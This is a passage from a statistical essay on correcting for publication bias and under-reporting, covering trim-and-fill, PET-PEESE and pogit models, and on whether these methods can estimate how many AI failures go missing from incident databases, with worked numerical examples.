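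Suppose ten trials of a drug find benefits of between 1 and 12 percentage points:

| Benefit found | Standard error | Distance from first centre (4.12) | Rank | Distance from final centre (3.74) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3.12 | 7 | −2.74 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | −2.12 | 5 | −1.74 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.12 | 3 | −0.74 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.12 | 1 | +0.26 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.88 | 2 | +1.26 | 3 |
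| 6 | 2 | +1.88 | 4 | +2.26 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | +2.88 | 6 | +3.26 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | +3.88 | 8 | +4.26 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | +5.88 | 9 | +6.26 | 9 |
| 12 | 4 | +7.88 | 10 | +8.26 | 10 |

The ordinary pooled estimate is 4.12. The ranks to the right of it add up to T = 39, so L₀ is (156 − 110) ÷ 19, or 2.4, which rounds to 2. The three farthest trials are all on the right, so R₀ is also 2. Removing the trials that found 10 and 12 moves the centre to 3.83. The trial that found 4 is now to the right of the centre, so T rises to 43 and both estimators give 3. Removing the trial that found 8 as well moves the centre to 3.74, but the ranks stay the same, so the algorithm stops. It then adds three imaginary trials with effects of about −0.5, −2.5 and −4.5, and the pooled estimate falls from 4.12 to 3.74.

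An estimate of three missing studies is weak evidence that any are missing. Even if the funnel is complete and symmetrical, R₀ is 3 or more about 6% of the time. In Duval and Tweedie's simulations with no missing studies, the L₀ estimate averaged one or two.

The estimated number of missing studies can also depend on how the analyst computes the centre. Duval and Tweedie reanalysed 13 trials that compared two kinds of malaria drug. R₀ was 0 and L₀ was 6 with a random-effects model, but both were 6 with a model that assumes one common effect. Filling in six trials reduced the estimated advantage of the newer drugs from 0.48 to 0.12 on a logarithmic scale, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant. They presented the method as a way to see how much a conclusion might change, and said they had no interest in the exact values of the imaginary studies. *Trim and Fill Analysis for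 'rma.uni' Objects*, the manual page for the standard software, metafor, likewise warns users not to treat the filled estimate as more valid than the original.

### Extrapolating to a perfectly precise study

Egger's regression, which Matthias Egger and colleagues introduced in 1997, fits a straight line through the funnel plot, with the effect as the outcome and the standard error as the predictor, and gives precise studies more weight. If the line slopes, the effects in imprecise studies differ systematically from those in precise ones. Egger's test checks whether the slope is larger than chance would explain.

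The same line also gives a corrected estimate, which is its value where the standard error is zero. This value predicts the result of an infinitely large study, which would not need a chance overestimate to be published. In a simulated example by Moreno and colleagues, the true effect was 0.40, the ordinary pooled estimate was 0.58 and the corrected estimate was 0.38.

A straight line isn't always the right shape, though. Stanley and Doucouliagos (2014), in *Meta-regression approximations to reduce publication selection bias*, start from the case in which journals publish only results that are significant in the expected direction. The average published effect is then

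true effect + (standard error) × λ(a − (true effect) ÷ (standard error))

where a is the significance threshold in standard errors, and λ(c) is the average of a standard normal variable, given that it exceeds c. If the true effect is zero, λ(a) is the same for every study. With a threshold of 1.96 it is about 2.34, so every published study overestimates by 2.34 of its own standard errors on average, and the points follow a straight line through zero. A test of whether the line meets the axis at zero, called the precision-effect test (PET), is therefore a reasonable test for whether there is any real effect.

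If the true effect isn't zero, the relationship is curved. Selection barely affects very precise studies, so the curve starts flat and bends upwards only where standard errors are large enough for some studies to miss significance. A straight line fitted to such points has too low an intercept, by 25% in an example that Stanley and Doucouliagos plot. Their alternative, PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error), uses the square of the standard error as the predictor, which gives a parabola that is flat at zero. In the combined procedure, PET-PEESE, the analyst reports the PEESE estimate if PET indicates a real effect and the PET estimate otherwise.

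For the ten trials in the table, PET estimates a benefit of 2.1 points and PEESE 3.2, compared with 3.7 from trim-and-fill and 4.1 without correction. The PET estimate is about two standard errors above zero, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided test. The analyst therefore reports a benefit of 3.2 points with the one-sided test or 2.1 with the two-sided test.

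### How well the corrections perform

Duval and Tweedie's simulations were encouraging, at least for larger meta-analyses. In one set, the true effect was zero, and they deleted the 10 lowest results out of 50. On average, R₀ estimated that 10.0 studies were missing and L₀ estimated 7.9, and the bias almost disappeared. When they deleted 10 out of 25, the average estimates were only 6.4 for R₀ and 4.6 for L₀, and about half the bias remained. These conditions were favourable because they deleted studies by exactly the rule that the method assumes and every study had the same true effect, as van den Heuvel, Almalik and Zhan (2020) point out in *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis*.

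True effects usually differ between studies, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. A common measure is I², the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences rather than chance. Moreno and colleagues tested trim-and-fill and several regression methods in 240 scenarios, with 5,000 simulated meta-analyses in each. They varied the number of studies (5 to 30), the true effect, the heterogeneity, and the rule for deleting studies. The most severe version of one rule kept every significant result but only a quarter of the results with a p-value above 0.2.

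No method was best throughout, and all of them got worse once I² exceeded about 50%. Several regression methods consistently did better than trim-and-fill, whose confidence intervals too often missed the true effect. Moreno and colleagues preferred two regressions, one that uses the squared standard error, as PEESE does, and one that uses the number of participants. The straight-line version often had little bias, but its estimates varied a lot between simulated datasets. Extrapolation would also work less well if all the studies were small, because the line would have to extend further beyond the data. Correcting only when an asymmetry test was significant did worse than always correcting, because the tests miss so much bias.

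Trim-and-fill performs poorly when effects differ widely between studies (high heterogeneity), according to Terrin and colleagues (2003) and Peters and colleagues (2007), both cited in *High-frequency oscillations in epilepsy and surgical outcome. A meta-analysis*. In that meta-analysis, the funnel plot was asymmetric in the unexpected direction, so the algorithm added studies with stronger results, which researchers have little reason to hide. Li and colleagues cite simulations in which trim-and-fill found missing studies in a substantial proportion of unbiased meta-analyses, because random scatter is rarely symmetrical. In *Correcting for Publication Bias in the Presence of Covariates*, Duval and Weinhandl extended the method to allow for known differences between studies. Heterogeneity reduced the extended method's performance, but it still removed a good deal of the bias.

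Simulations can't settle which correction is best, because the ranking depends on how the simulated studies are generated. *Correcting for Bias in Psychology* (Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues, 2019) compared the leading methods under conditions meant to resemble those in psychology, including questionable research practices, and found that no method was consistently best. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis with continuous outcomes* (2024) favours PET-PEESE, partly because it performs well across different amounts of random variation. But van den Heuvel and colleagues found that equally common ways of simulating studies can lead to different conclusions about both PET-PEESE and trim-and-fill.

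It is more informative to test a correction where somebody knows the right answer. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the journals' version of trials of 12 antidepressants with the FDA's records. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 were published as positive. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared in journals as if they had been positive. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's records and 0.41 in the journals. (Huang and colleagues' benchmark for these trials, 0.344, comes from a separate analysis.)

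On the published antidepressant trials, trim-and-fill adds 18 imaginary trials and reduces the estimate from 0.41 to 0.36, about half of the necessary correction. On the FDA's full records, where nothing is missing, it still adds eight. A straight-line Egger regression greatly overcorrects, giving 0.13. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, used a regression adjustment that brought the journal estimate close to the FDA's, but this result comes from one set of trials, all with commercial sponsors. Part of the bias came from changes to the results themselves, which none of these methods models directly.

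Corrections did less well in a broader test by Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020). *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* compared meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects with large replications whose researchers had committed to publish whatever they found. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the replications did. Trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model did not substantially improve the meta-analytic estimates. The replications may have differed from the original studies in other ways, so publication bias need not explain the entire gap, but anyone relying on the corrected estimates would still have been badly wrong about what a new experiment would find.

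In *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2023) try to avoid choosing a single method. They fit many selection models and PET-PEESE regressions to the same studies and average the estimates, giving more weight to models that the data support. This averaging did comparatively well on the replication pairs. It protects against relying on one wrong model, but can't help if every model in the set is wrong.

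### Trim-and-fill on a list of incidents

Trim-and-fill needs an estimated effect and a standard error for each unit, and an incident has neither. If a chatbot error cost a company $53,000, that figure is the loss from one incident, not an imprecise estimate of a severity that all chatbot errors share. An analyst could still use each incident's severity as its effect and give all incidents the same standard error, which would make the centre of the funnel plot the unweighted average of the severities.

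In a hypothetical example, a list includes all 15 incidents that occurred, with costs in thousands of dollars of 3, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 17, 20, 24, 28, 34, 41, 53, 72 and 125. These are evenly spaced percentiles of a lognormal distribution, rounded to whole numbers. This distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale but has a long right tail in dollars, which is plausible for a list with many small losses and a few large ones.

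The average cost is 31.1. The two most expensive incidents are farther above the average than the cheapest is below it, so γ is 2 and R₀ is 1. Removing the most expensive incident lowers the average to 24.4. The incident that cost 53 is now farther from the average than any incident below it, so R₀ rises to 2. After two more rounds, R₀ settles at 4 and the average at 16.

The algorithm has now reported four mild incidents as missing, although they never existed. Their costs are −$9,000, −$21,000, −$40,000 and −$93,000, the mirror images of the four largest costs, which would mean that each incident saved money. Adding them to the list reduces the average cost from $31,100 to $16,000. metafor has an option that stops the added values from going below a chosen limit. A limit of zero would change these four costs to zero, but the software would still report four missing incidents.

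This happens because costs can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. An incident that costs more than twice the average can't have a counterpart equally far below the average, even in a complete database, because that counterpart would need a negative cost.

L₀ does better on this list. The ranks above the average add up to 44, so L₀ is (176 − 240) ÷ 29, or −2.2, which becomes zero. That is correct, but L₀ gives the same answer when incidents really are missing. Suppose the five cheapest incidents never reach the database. L₀ still reports none missing, and R₀ falls from 4 to 1. Taking logarithms of the costs, which makes the complete list almost symmetrical, doesn't help either:

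| True state of the list | R₀, in dollars | L₀, in dollars | R₀ and L₀, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Five cheapest incidents missing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the estimates is higher when mild incidents are missing, and R₀ in dollars is lower. Fifteen incidents is a small sample, and a longer list with more incidents missing from the left might produce a signal on the logarithmic scale. But to interpret that signal, an analyst would have to know that the complete list was symmetrical on that scale, and nothing about AI failures guarantees this. In a set of trials, random error makes the results roughly symmetrical around the effect, at least if true effects don't vary too unevenly, whereas the severities of incidents vary because the harms themselves do.

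The regression methods can't even start. If all incidents have the same standard error, there is no slope to estimate and no more precise incident to extrapolate towards. (metafor normally uses such a regression to decide on which side studies are missing, so the analyst here must make that choice too.)

### Audits of failure rates as the units

The methods make more sense if each unit is a study that estimates a failure rate, such as an audit that counts the harmful replies in 200 test conversations with a chatbot. Each estimate has a standard error, so several audits of similar systems could form a funnel plot. Some audits probably stay unpublished because of their results.

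Correcting these audits for publication bias would give a better estimate of how often chatbots fail in tests, but it wouldn't use the incident database or estimate how many incidents the database had missed. If the test conversations resembled real use, multiplying the corrected rate by exposure would estimate the true number of failures, which could then be compared with the number of incidents on record. That would be a different correction, with the audits as auxiliary information.

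Audits could be missing from either side of the funnel. An academic who finds an alarming failure rate can publish it, but one who finds a low rate may not be able to. A company auditing its own product has the opposite incentive. In a passage that Palmer and colleagues reproduce, Moreno and colleagues raised the same concern about drug side effects, warning that sponsors may want to hide significant safety results rather than insignificant ones, so methods designed for studies of a drug's benefits might be unsuitable. If academics hide low rates and companies hide high ones, the funnel could lose studies on both sides and remain symmetrical.

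Failure rates also cause a mathematical problem, because the standard error of a proportion depends on the proportion. Suppose many audits each examine 200 conversations with a chatbot whose true failure rate is 2%, and all of them are published. By chance, one audit finds 2 failures and another finds 6. Meta-analysts often convert proportions into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of failures to successes, whose standard error is the square root of (1 ÷ failures + 1 ÷ successes). That gives 0.71 for the first audit and 0.41 for the second. The audits that happened to find few failures look imprecise, so the funnel leans left at the bottom, as if small audits with *high* failure rates had gone unpublished.

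On the plain percentage scale, the funnel plot's asymmetry reverses. The audit with 2 failures has an estimated rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.7 points, and the one with 6 has an estimated rate of 3% with a standard error of 1.2 points. The less precise audits now have the higher rates, as if someone had withheld audits with low rates. The same complete set of audits can therefore suggest opposite kinds of publication bias, depending on the scale.

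Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues confirmed the log-odds problem with simulations in their 2014 paper, *In meta-analyses of proportion studies, funnel plots were found to be an inaccurate method of assessing publication bias*. When the true proportion was close to 0 or 1, conventional funnel plots were asymmetrical even without publication bias. Plotting results against the number of participants removed the asymmetry. This would be easy to do for AI audits, which normally report how many conversations or tasks they tested. It would matter most for rare failures, which are most of what incident databases record.

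The closest literature is probably on medical diagnostic tests, where each study estimates how often a test misses sick patients and how often it wrongly flags healthy ones. Bürkner and Doebler (2014), in *Testing for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta-Analysis*, simulated such studies and found that regression and rank-correlation tests either raised too many false alarms or missed too much bias. Trim-and-fill did better as a test when there were enough studies and both error rates were first combined into a single measure of accuracy, the log diagnostic odds ratio. Most AI audits couldn't use this approach directly because they report only one rate.

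Bürkner and Doebler describe two further problems that AI audits would share. Diagnostic studies usually report error rates without testing a hypothesis, so there is often no significance threshold at which the chance of publication should jump. Studies also use different cut-offs for a positive result, which can create asymmetry or conceal it. Chatbot auditors may likewise differ in what they count as harmful, with one including any reply that omits a crisis line and another only replies that encourage self-harm. Such differences could easily push I² well above 50%, the level at which Moreno and colleagues found that every correction performed worse.

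## A selection model for reported AI failures

Selection models are easier to apply to AI incidents than funnel plots are. One part of the model describes how failures occur, and the other describes which failures reach the database. Ecologists have used such models for more than a decade because animal sightings depend on where people go as well as where the animals live.

### Failures as a thinned Poisson process

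A Poisson process is a standard model for events that happen at random and independently of one another. It needs only an average rate, which can vary over time and between kinds of event. If an AI system fails 20 times a month on average, the number of failures in a given month follows a Poisson distribution with a mean and variance of 20.

Let r(s, a) be the rate of failures with severity s and salience a, and let p(s, a) be their reporting probability. If each failure reaches the database independently of the others, the reports form what statisticians call a thinned Poisson process, which is the original process with some events removed at random. A thinned Poisson process is itself a Poisson process, and for each combination of severity and salience

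expected reports = exposure × r(s, a) × p(s, a)

The function p does the same job as the weight function in a meta-analysis.

Research on other kinds of harm suggests that p depends on both severity and salience. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the reporting probability rises with an incident's severity. Fetzer and Garg (2025), who analysed 135 million news articles, found that foreign coverage of a disaster is strongly related to the number of deaths, but that earthquakes and wildfires get more attention than floods and droughts. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, estimated that a drought must kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on US television news.

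The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI. A faulty update can cause thousands of failures at once, and reporters look for similar cases after a scandal. Reports therefore arrive in clusters, and their counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so the Poisson model will overstate the precision of the estimates.

### Why reports can't separate the two parts

The probability of observing any set of reports depends on r and p only through their product. If we multiply every failure rate by ten and divide every reporting probability by ten, the model predicts the same reports. Even unlimited data from the same database would determine only the product, not r and p separately. As with unpublished studies, the data give a lower limit for the true number of failures, roughly the number of reports, but no upper limit.

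The variance of the monthly counts doesn't reveal the reporting probability either. If exactly 100 failures happened every month and 90% were reported, the counts would vary much less than if exactly 9,000 happened and 1% were reported, although both would average 90. But if the number of failures is itself Poisson, with a mean of 100 or 9,000, the reports are Poisson with a variance of 90 in both cases. Analysts often replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which allows extra variation. This doesn't reveal the reporting probability either, because a thinned negative binomial count is also negative binomial with the same dispersion parameter, as Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) note in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*.

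Ecologists came to the same conclusion about sightings. Fithian and Hastie (2012), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, explain that sightings show how often people see a species, whereas researchers usually want to know how often it occurs. Without other data or assumptions, sightings can give at best a relative rate of occurrence, such as twice as many animals per square kilometre in forest as in grassland. Even that requires people to notice the same share of animals everywhere. This condition fails in their koala example, where sightings cluster near roads and cities, probably because that is where the people are.

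### An average and a total

In the earlier meta-analysis example, halving every publication weight left the corrected mean unchanged but doubled the number of studies. The reason is clearest from inverse probability weighting, which counts each report as 1 ÷ p failures. For a list of incidents with known reporting probabilities, the two estimates are

average severity = sum of (severity ÷ p) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ p)

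number of failures = sum of (1 ÷ p)

Halving every p doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the first formula, so the average stays the same. In the second formula, nothing cancels the change, so the estimated number of failures doubles, and so does the estimated failure rate. A meta-analyst can therefore ignore the absolute scale of the weights, but someone estimating a failure rate needs to know it.

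Suppose people used a system 100 million times and a database holds 78 reports about it: 50 of mild failures, 20 of moderate ones and 8 of severe ones. The table compares two sets of reporting probabilities.

| Severity | Reports | p, higher set | Implied failures | p, lower set | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.001 | 50,000 |
| Moderate | 20 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.05 | 400 |
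| Severe | 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Total | 78 | | 5,210 | | 50,410 |

The two sets of reporting probabilities fit the data equally well, because each one, combined with the failures it implies, predicts 50 mild, 20 moderate and 8 severe reports. The failure rate is about 52 per million uses with the higher set and 504 with the lower one. Nearly all of the difference comes from mild failures, and both sets imply the same number of severe ones.

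Suppose that a mild failure costs $1,000, a moderate one $10,000 and a severe one $1 million. The 78 reported failures cost $106,000 on average. With the higher set of reporting probabilities, the estimated average over all failures is about $3,300. Halving every probability in that set leaves the average unchanged but raises the estimated number of failures to 10,420. The lower set reduces the average to about $1,300 because it also changes the probabilities relative to one another.

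Incident reports have no significance threshold from which to estimate the relative weights, so for AI failures even the relative reporting probabilities must come from another source. The uncertainty is smaller for total harm. The total cost is $17 million with the higher set of probabilities and $64 million with the lower set, a factor of about 4 rather than 10, because severe failures account for much of the cost and most of them reach the database.

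### Weighting each report

Inverse probability weighting is easy to apply to incidents if we know the reporting probabilities. Under the Poisson model, the variance of the estimated number of failures is approximately the sum of 1 ÷ p² over the reports. For the higher set of probabilities, that is

50 × 10,000 + 20 × 100 + 8 × 1.56 ≈ 502,000

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 709, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3,800 to 6,600 failures. The mild reports contribute more than 99% of the variance. One more mild report would add 100 failures to the estimate, while one more severe report would add 1.25.

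For the lower set, the standard error is about 7,070 and the interval runs from roughly 36,500 to 64,300. The two intervals don't come close to overlapping. Each treats the reporting probabilities as known and reflects only chance in which failures reached the database. An analyst who published either interval without varying the probabilities would badly mislead readers about what the data can show.

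The weights also need to reflect salience. Suppose that 45 of the 50 mild reports concern a famous company whose mild failures have a reporting probability of 0.02, and the other 5 concern obscure companies with a probability of 0.0005. The correct estimate is 45/0.02 + 5/0.0005, or 12,250 mild failures. If the analyst gave every mild report the average probability among the 50, about 0.018, the estimate would be only 2,770. It would be too low because the obscure companies cause most of the failures but account for only 5 of the 50 reports in the average.

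The method cannot account for kinds of harm that never reach the database, because it only weights existing reports. If a credit-scoring model penalises thousands of people and nobody publicises it, there is no report to weight, and the estimate omits those people even if the other probabilities are accurate.

A very small reporting probability is nearly as much of a problem as a probability of zero. If 1,000 of the false lines in medical notes occur, each with the illustrative reporting probability of 0.0003, the database will contain none of them about 74% of the time, and they will add nothing to the estimate. If it contains one, that report counts as 3,333 failures. The estimate is right on average across many hypothetical databases, but in any actual database it is either far too low or far too high.

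### Models for under-reported counts

Economists and epidemiologists often have only counts, such as the number of tuberculosis cases that each district recorded. In 1993, Rainer Winkelmann and Klaus Zimmermann introduced a model for such data called the Poisson-logit, or pogit. It has one equation for how many events occur in group i and another for the chance that each is reported:

mean number of events = exp(α₀ + α × xᵢ)

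reporting probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β₀ − β × wᵢ))

Here x stands for things that affect how often events occur, and w for things that affect reporting. The intercepts α₀ and β₀ set the overall levels of event frequency and reporting probability, and the slopes α and β describe differences between groups. The exponential keeps the mean number of events positive, and the logit formula keeps the reporting probability between 0 and 1. For AI incidents, each group might be one type of system in one country and year, with the number of users in x and the strength of the local press in w.

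The pogit model allows for differences in reporting, but it can't always separate them from differences in occurrence. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2008), in *Identification issues in models for underreported counts*, show that if the same variables appear in the equations for reporting and occurrence, every solution has another that fits equally well. Suppose 100 failures occur in each of two countries, and the database records 75 from one and 20 from the other. In the other solution, the countries have 300 and 25 failures, with reporting probabilities of 25% and 80%. Both solutions predict counts of 75 and 20, but in the second, the country with better reporting appears to have worse reporting and twelve times as many failures.

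A well-known example in economics has almost exactly this problem. Winkelmann used a pogit model to study how many job offers German men received, based on data about the jobs they accepted. In Winkelmann's solution, education slightly reduces the number of offers and greatly increases the chance of accepting one. Using the same data and equations, Papadopoulos and Santos Silva found another solution that fits marginally better, in which education greatly increases offers and greatly reduces the chance of accepting one. Only the assumption that being single affects acceptance but not offers distinguished the two solutions mathematically, and being single turned out to have little effect on acceptance.

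Knowing the direction of one effect is enough to rule out the mirror image. For example, an analyst could reasonably assume that, other things being equal, fame doesn't make a company's failures less likely to reach the database. A variable that affects only reporting also rules out the mirror image, provided its effect isn't too weak. A variable that affects only occurrence doesn't rule it out, because its effect on occurrence is the same in both solutions.

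Even with the mirror image ruled out, the overall level of reporting is still unknown. In theory, it can be estimated from the logit formula because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 1. Suppose three countries have equal numbers of failures but increasingly active newspapers, and each step up triples the odds of a report (the chance that a failure reaches the database divided by the chance that it doesn't). If the reporting probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the number of reports doubles and then rises by a factor of only 1.5, which shows that reporting is close to its ceiling.

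If the lowest probability is 0.001, however, the number of reports rises by a factor of 2.994 and then 2.982. If it is 0.0001, the factors are 2.9994 and 2.998. An analyst would need about ten million reports to distinguish these two cases at two standard errors, whereas the largest AI incident database has fewer than 20,000 entries. Even with ten million reports, the answer would depend on the logit formula being exactly right.

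Mottier, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability*, studied this problem for animal sightings. They proved that in a simple case the formula does determine the level if the chance of a sighting varies between places. They then simulated 20 years of sightings with typical probabilities of around 3%. When they estimated the level of reporting separately for each year, some estimates were off by more than 100% on average, and the 95% intervals for the overall levels contained the truth less than half the time. The estimates improved considerably when they assumed that each year's level came from a common distribution, with most of the improvement coming in the first five to ten years of data. The levels were still much less certain than the slopes.

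When Mottier and colleagues applied the model to 15 years of sightings of coypus, large rodents that have invaded southern France, estimated abundance tended to rise in years when the estimated level of reporting fell, and vice versa. We would expect this if the model could estimate only the product of abundance and reporting and was dividing it arbitrarily. Checking the fit wouldn't expose the problem, because the check compares the model with sightings rather than with the number of animals. For AI incidents, the assumption of a common distribution would also be harder to defend, since press interest in AI has changed so much over the past decade.

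### Where the missing level comes from

Stoner and colleagues took the level from outside the data. Brazil requires doctors to report every case of tuberculosis, but some go unrecorded. The team modelled the counts in 557 small regions from 2012 to 2014. They used unemployment, urbanisation, crowding and the share of indigenous people to explain how common the disease was. To explain reporting, they used the share of patients who began treatment within a day, a sign of how well the local programme worked.

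Many combinations of disease rate and reporting probability have the same product and so fit these data equally well. Stoner and colleagues therefore gave the average reporting probability an informative prior, a distribution that expresses what they knew before looking at the counts. The World Health Organization had used inventory studies, which look for known cases that are missing from official records, to estimate that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in the three years. Stoner and colleagues used these estimates to centre the prior on about 88%, with a 95% range of roughly 70% to 96%. They then estimated that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unrecorded each year, and that cases in regions with very slow treatment were about two-thirds as likely to be reported as cases in regions with very fast treatment.

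The counts allowed a comparison between regions, but most of the information about the national level came from the prior. This worked well because the prior was already narrow. At 70% reporting, the true number of cases is 1.43 times the recorded number, and at 96% it is 1.04 times. But if an analyst of mild AI failures thinks the reporting probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the multiplier is between 100 and 10,000, and the incident counts do almost nothing to narrow that range.

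In simulations by Stoner and colleagues, when the prior was somewhat too high, the data moved the estimate towards the truth. A confident prior far from the truth gave intervals that often missed the true counts. But the simulated reporting probabilities ranged from about 12% to 88%, where the logit curve bends visibly, so data on AI incidents probably wouldn't correct the prior as well.

In the simulations, when Stoner and colleagues swapped the variables for occurrence and reporting between the two equations, the corrected counts were worse than if they had used neither variable. For AI, it is often unclear which equation a variable belongs in. A company's size, for example, affects how many people use its products, how much it spends on safety and how interested reporters are in its mistakes. Stoner and colleagues suggest leaving out a variable if there is serious doubt about where it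 belongs, but leaving out company size would also be unsatisfactory.

Better data can replace a prior. Stoner and colleagues found that adding some completely reported counts reduced uncertainty more than a stronger prior did. *Sparse Bayesian modelling of underreported count data* (Dvorzak and Wagner, 2016) identifies its model partly with validation data, in which the true counts are known. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) pools animal sightings with systematic surveys. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, instead add constraints to the pogit model. They treated hospital admissions for injuries as the reported counts and compared their corrections with total injuries, which the model had not used. They conclude that the method can separate occurrence from reporting "given sufficient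 expert information".

### Crowded news days

A variable that affects whether AI failures are reported but not whether they occur could help, if researchers can find one. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and the amount of other news is a promising candidate. Eisensee and Strömberg describe two storms in India, about a year apart, that killed 250 and 278 people. US television covered the less deadly storm, which struck when there was little other news, but not the other, which struck on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta.

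Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, about 10% of which appeared on the main US evening news programmes. They measured how crowded the news was by the minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. An extra 2.4 minutes, or two standard deviations, reduced the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points. The Olympic Games reduced it by about 5 points. Neither crowded news nor the Olympics was related to the number of people killed or affected, after controlling for the season, year, country and type of disaster.

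The same approach could work for AI incidents, since an Olympic final presumably doesn't affect how often an AI medical scribe invents symptoms. It wouldn't work with events that also affect the number of failures. Elections fill the news but also encourage people to make deepfakes, and a major AI launch changes how many people use AI. Big events may also crowd out fewer stories online than in a half-hour broadcast. And some reports that seem to be missing after a busy week may only be late, since a database can add an incident months afterward, when it comes to court.

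Suppose a database receives an average of 10 reports about incidents from a quiet week and 6 about incidents from a crowded one, with the same exposure and failure rate. The reporting probability in crowded weeks is then 60% of that in quiet weeks, and crowding reduces the number of reports by an average of 4 per crowded week. But there could be 20 failures a week with reporting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, or 2,000 with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.003. The failure rate cancels when we divide one count by the other, so we can estimate the ratio of the reporting probabilities but not their values.

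Eisensee and Strömberg didn't have this problem because they also had a register of disasters, compiled by a research centre mainly from official figures. With the register, they could count the disasters that received no coverage, which made up about 90% of the total. They used news crowding to learn what affected coverage.

We could try to recover the level from the logit formula by comparing failures of different severity. Suppose a crowded week halves the odds of a report for every failure. In the example with 78 reports, reports of severe failures would fall by 17% with either set of probabilities. Reports of mild failures would fall by 49.7% with the higher set and 50.0% with the lower one. We could therefore tell that most severe failures reach the database and most mild ones don't, but not whether the total is 5,210 or 50,410.

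News crowding can also be used to study only failures that are borderline newsworthy. A fatal driverless-car crash would make the news in almost any week, while a false line in a patient's notes would go unreported even in the quietest one. Small effects would be hard to detect too. If crowding reduced reports by 10%, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 1,450 incidents, drawn from equal numbers of quiet and crowded weeks. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had collected only about that many in total by spring 2026.

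### Attempts to correct AI incident counts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of a selection model, trim-and-fill or any other publication-bias method to an AI incident database. The closest work, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses methods from public health to adjust AIID counts in up to three steps. It estimates how many recent incidents haven't yet reached the database, divides by a measure of exposure, and uses Google search data to remove the effect of changes in public attention.

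For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025 and measured exposure by miles driven in California. They did not adjust for attention because they judged spikes in coverage too brief to matter. For deepfakes, they had no direct measure of use, so they used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. They measured attention by worldwide searches for "deepfake". If people search for the word because deepfake fraud is increasing, this adjustment could remove part of a real increase. Even a perfect measure of attention would correct only for changes in reporting over time, and the share of incidents reported would remain unknown.

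California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the AIID series with much fuller records. They concluded that their method and similar ones are "inadequate for risk determinations". They recommend giving the adjusted figures to a panel of experts, who would judge whether a type of incident is, for example, rare, expanding rapidly, or established but under control.

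Other researchers describe the bias without correcting it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, uses AIID counts in an index of harm and identifies two opposing biases. Growing public attention increases reports, while incidents becoming less newsworthy as AI becomes routine reduces them. The proposal suggests that the second effect is much larger, but doesn't estimate either one.

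Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, examine how much more harm results when AI systems act with less human oversight. They propose calculating the range of possible answers for a given fraction of unreported incidents, but they don't apply this method to any data. The analyst has to supply the fraction, and the range widens as it increases.

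## Estimating unreported mild incidents from the severity of reported ones

Severe failures might let us estimate the overall level of reporting, which a selection model can't determine from the reports alone. If nearly all severe failures reach the database, and we know how much more common mild failures are, we can calculate how many mild failures to expect. Subtracting the number reported gives an estimate of how many are missing. Unlike trim-and-fill, this method doesn't require severities to be distributed symmetrically.

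The usual assumption is a power law, in which the number of failures that cost more than x dollars is proportional to x^−a. The tail exponent a sets how quickly failures become rarer as their cost rises. Suppose a database holds 60 incidents that cost more than $1,000, including 10 that cost more than $100,000, and that no failure above $100,000 is missing. Because $100,000 is 100 times $1,000,

failures above $1,000 = 10 × 100^a

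| Tail exponent a | Failures above $1,000 | Missing from the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 250 | about 190 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 940 |
| 1.3 | about 4,000 | about 3,900 |

Ten incidents are too few to estimate the exponent precisely. The standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of incidents, so an estimate of 1 from 10 incidents has a standard error of about 0.3. The 95% interval for the number of failures runs from about 58 to 17,000, and its lower end is below the 60 incidents already on record. Narrowing the interval to a factor of two in either direction would require about 170 incidents above $100,000.

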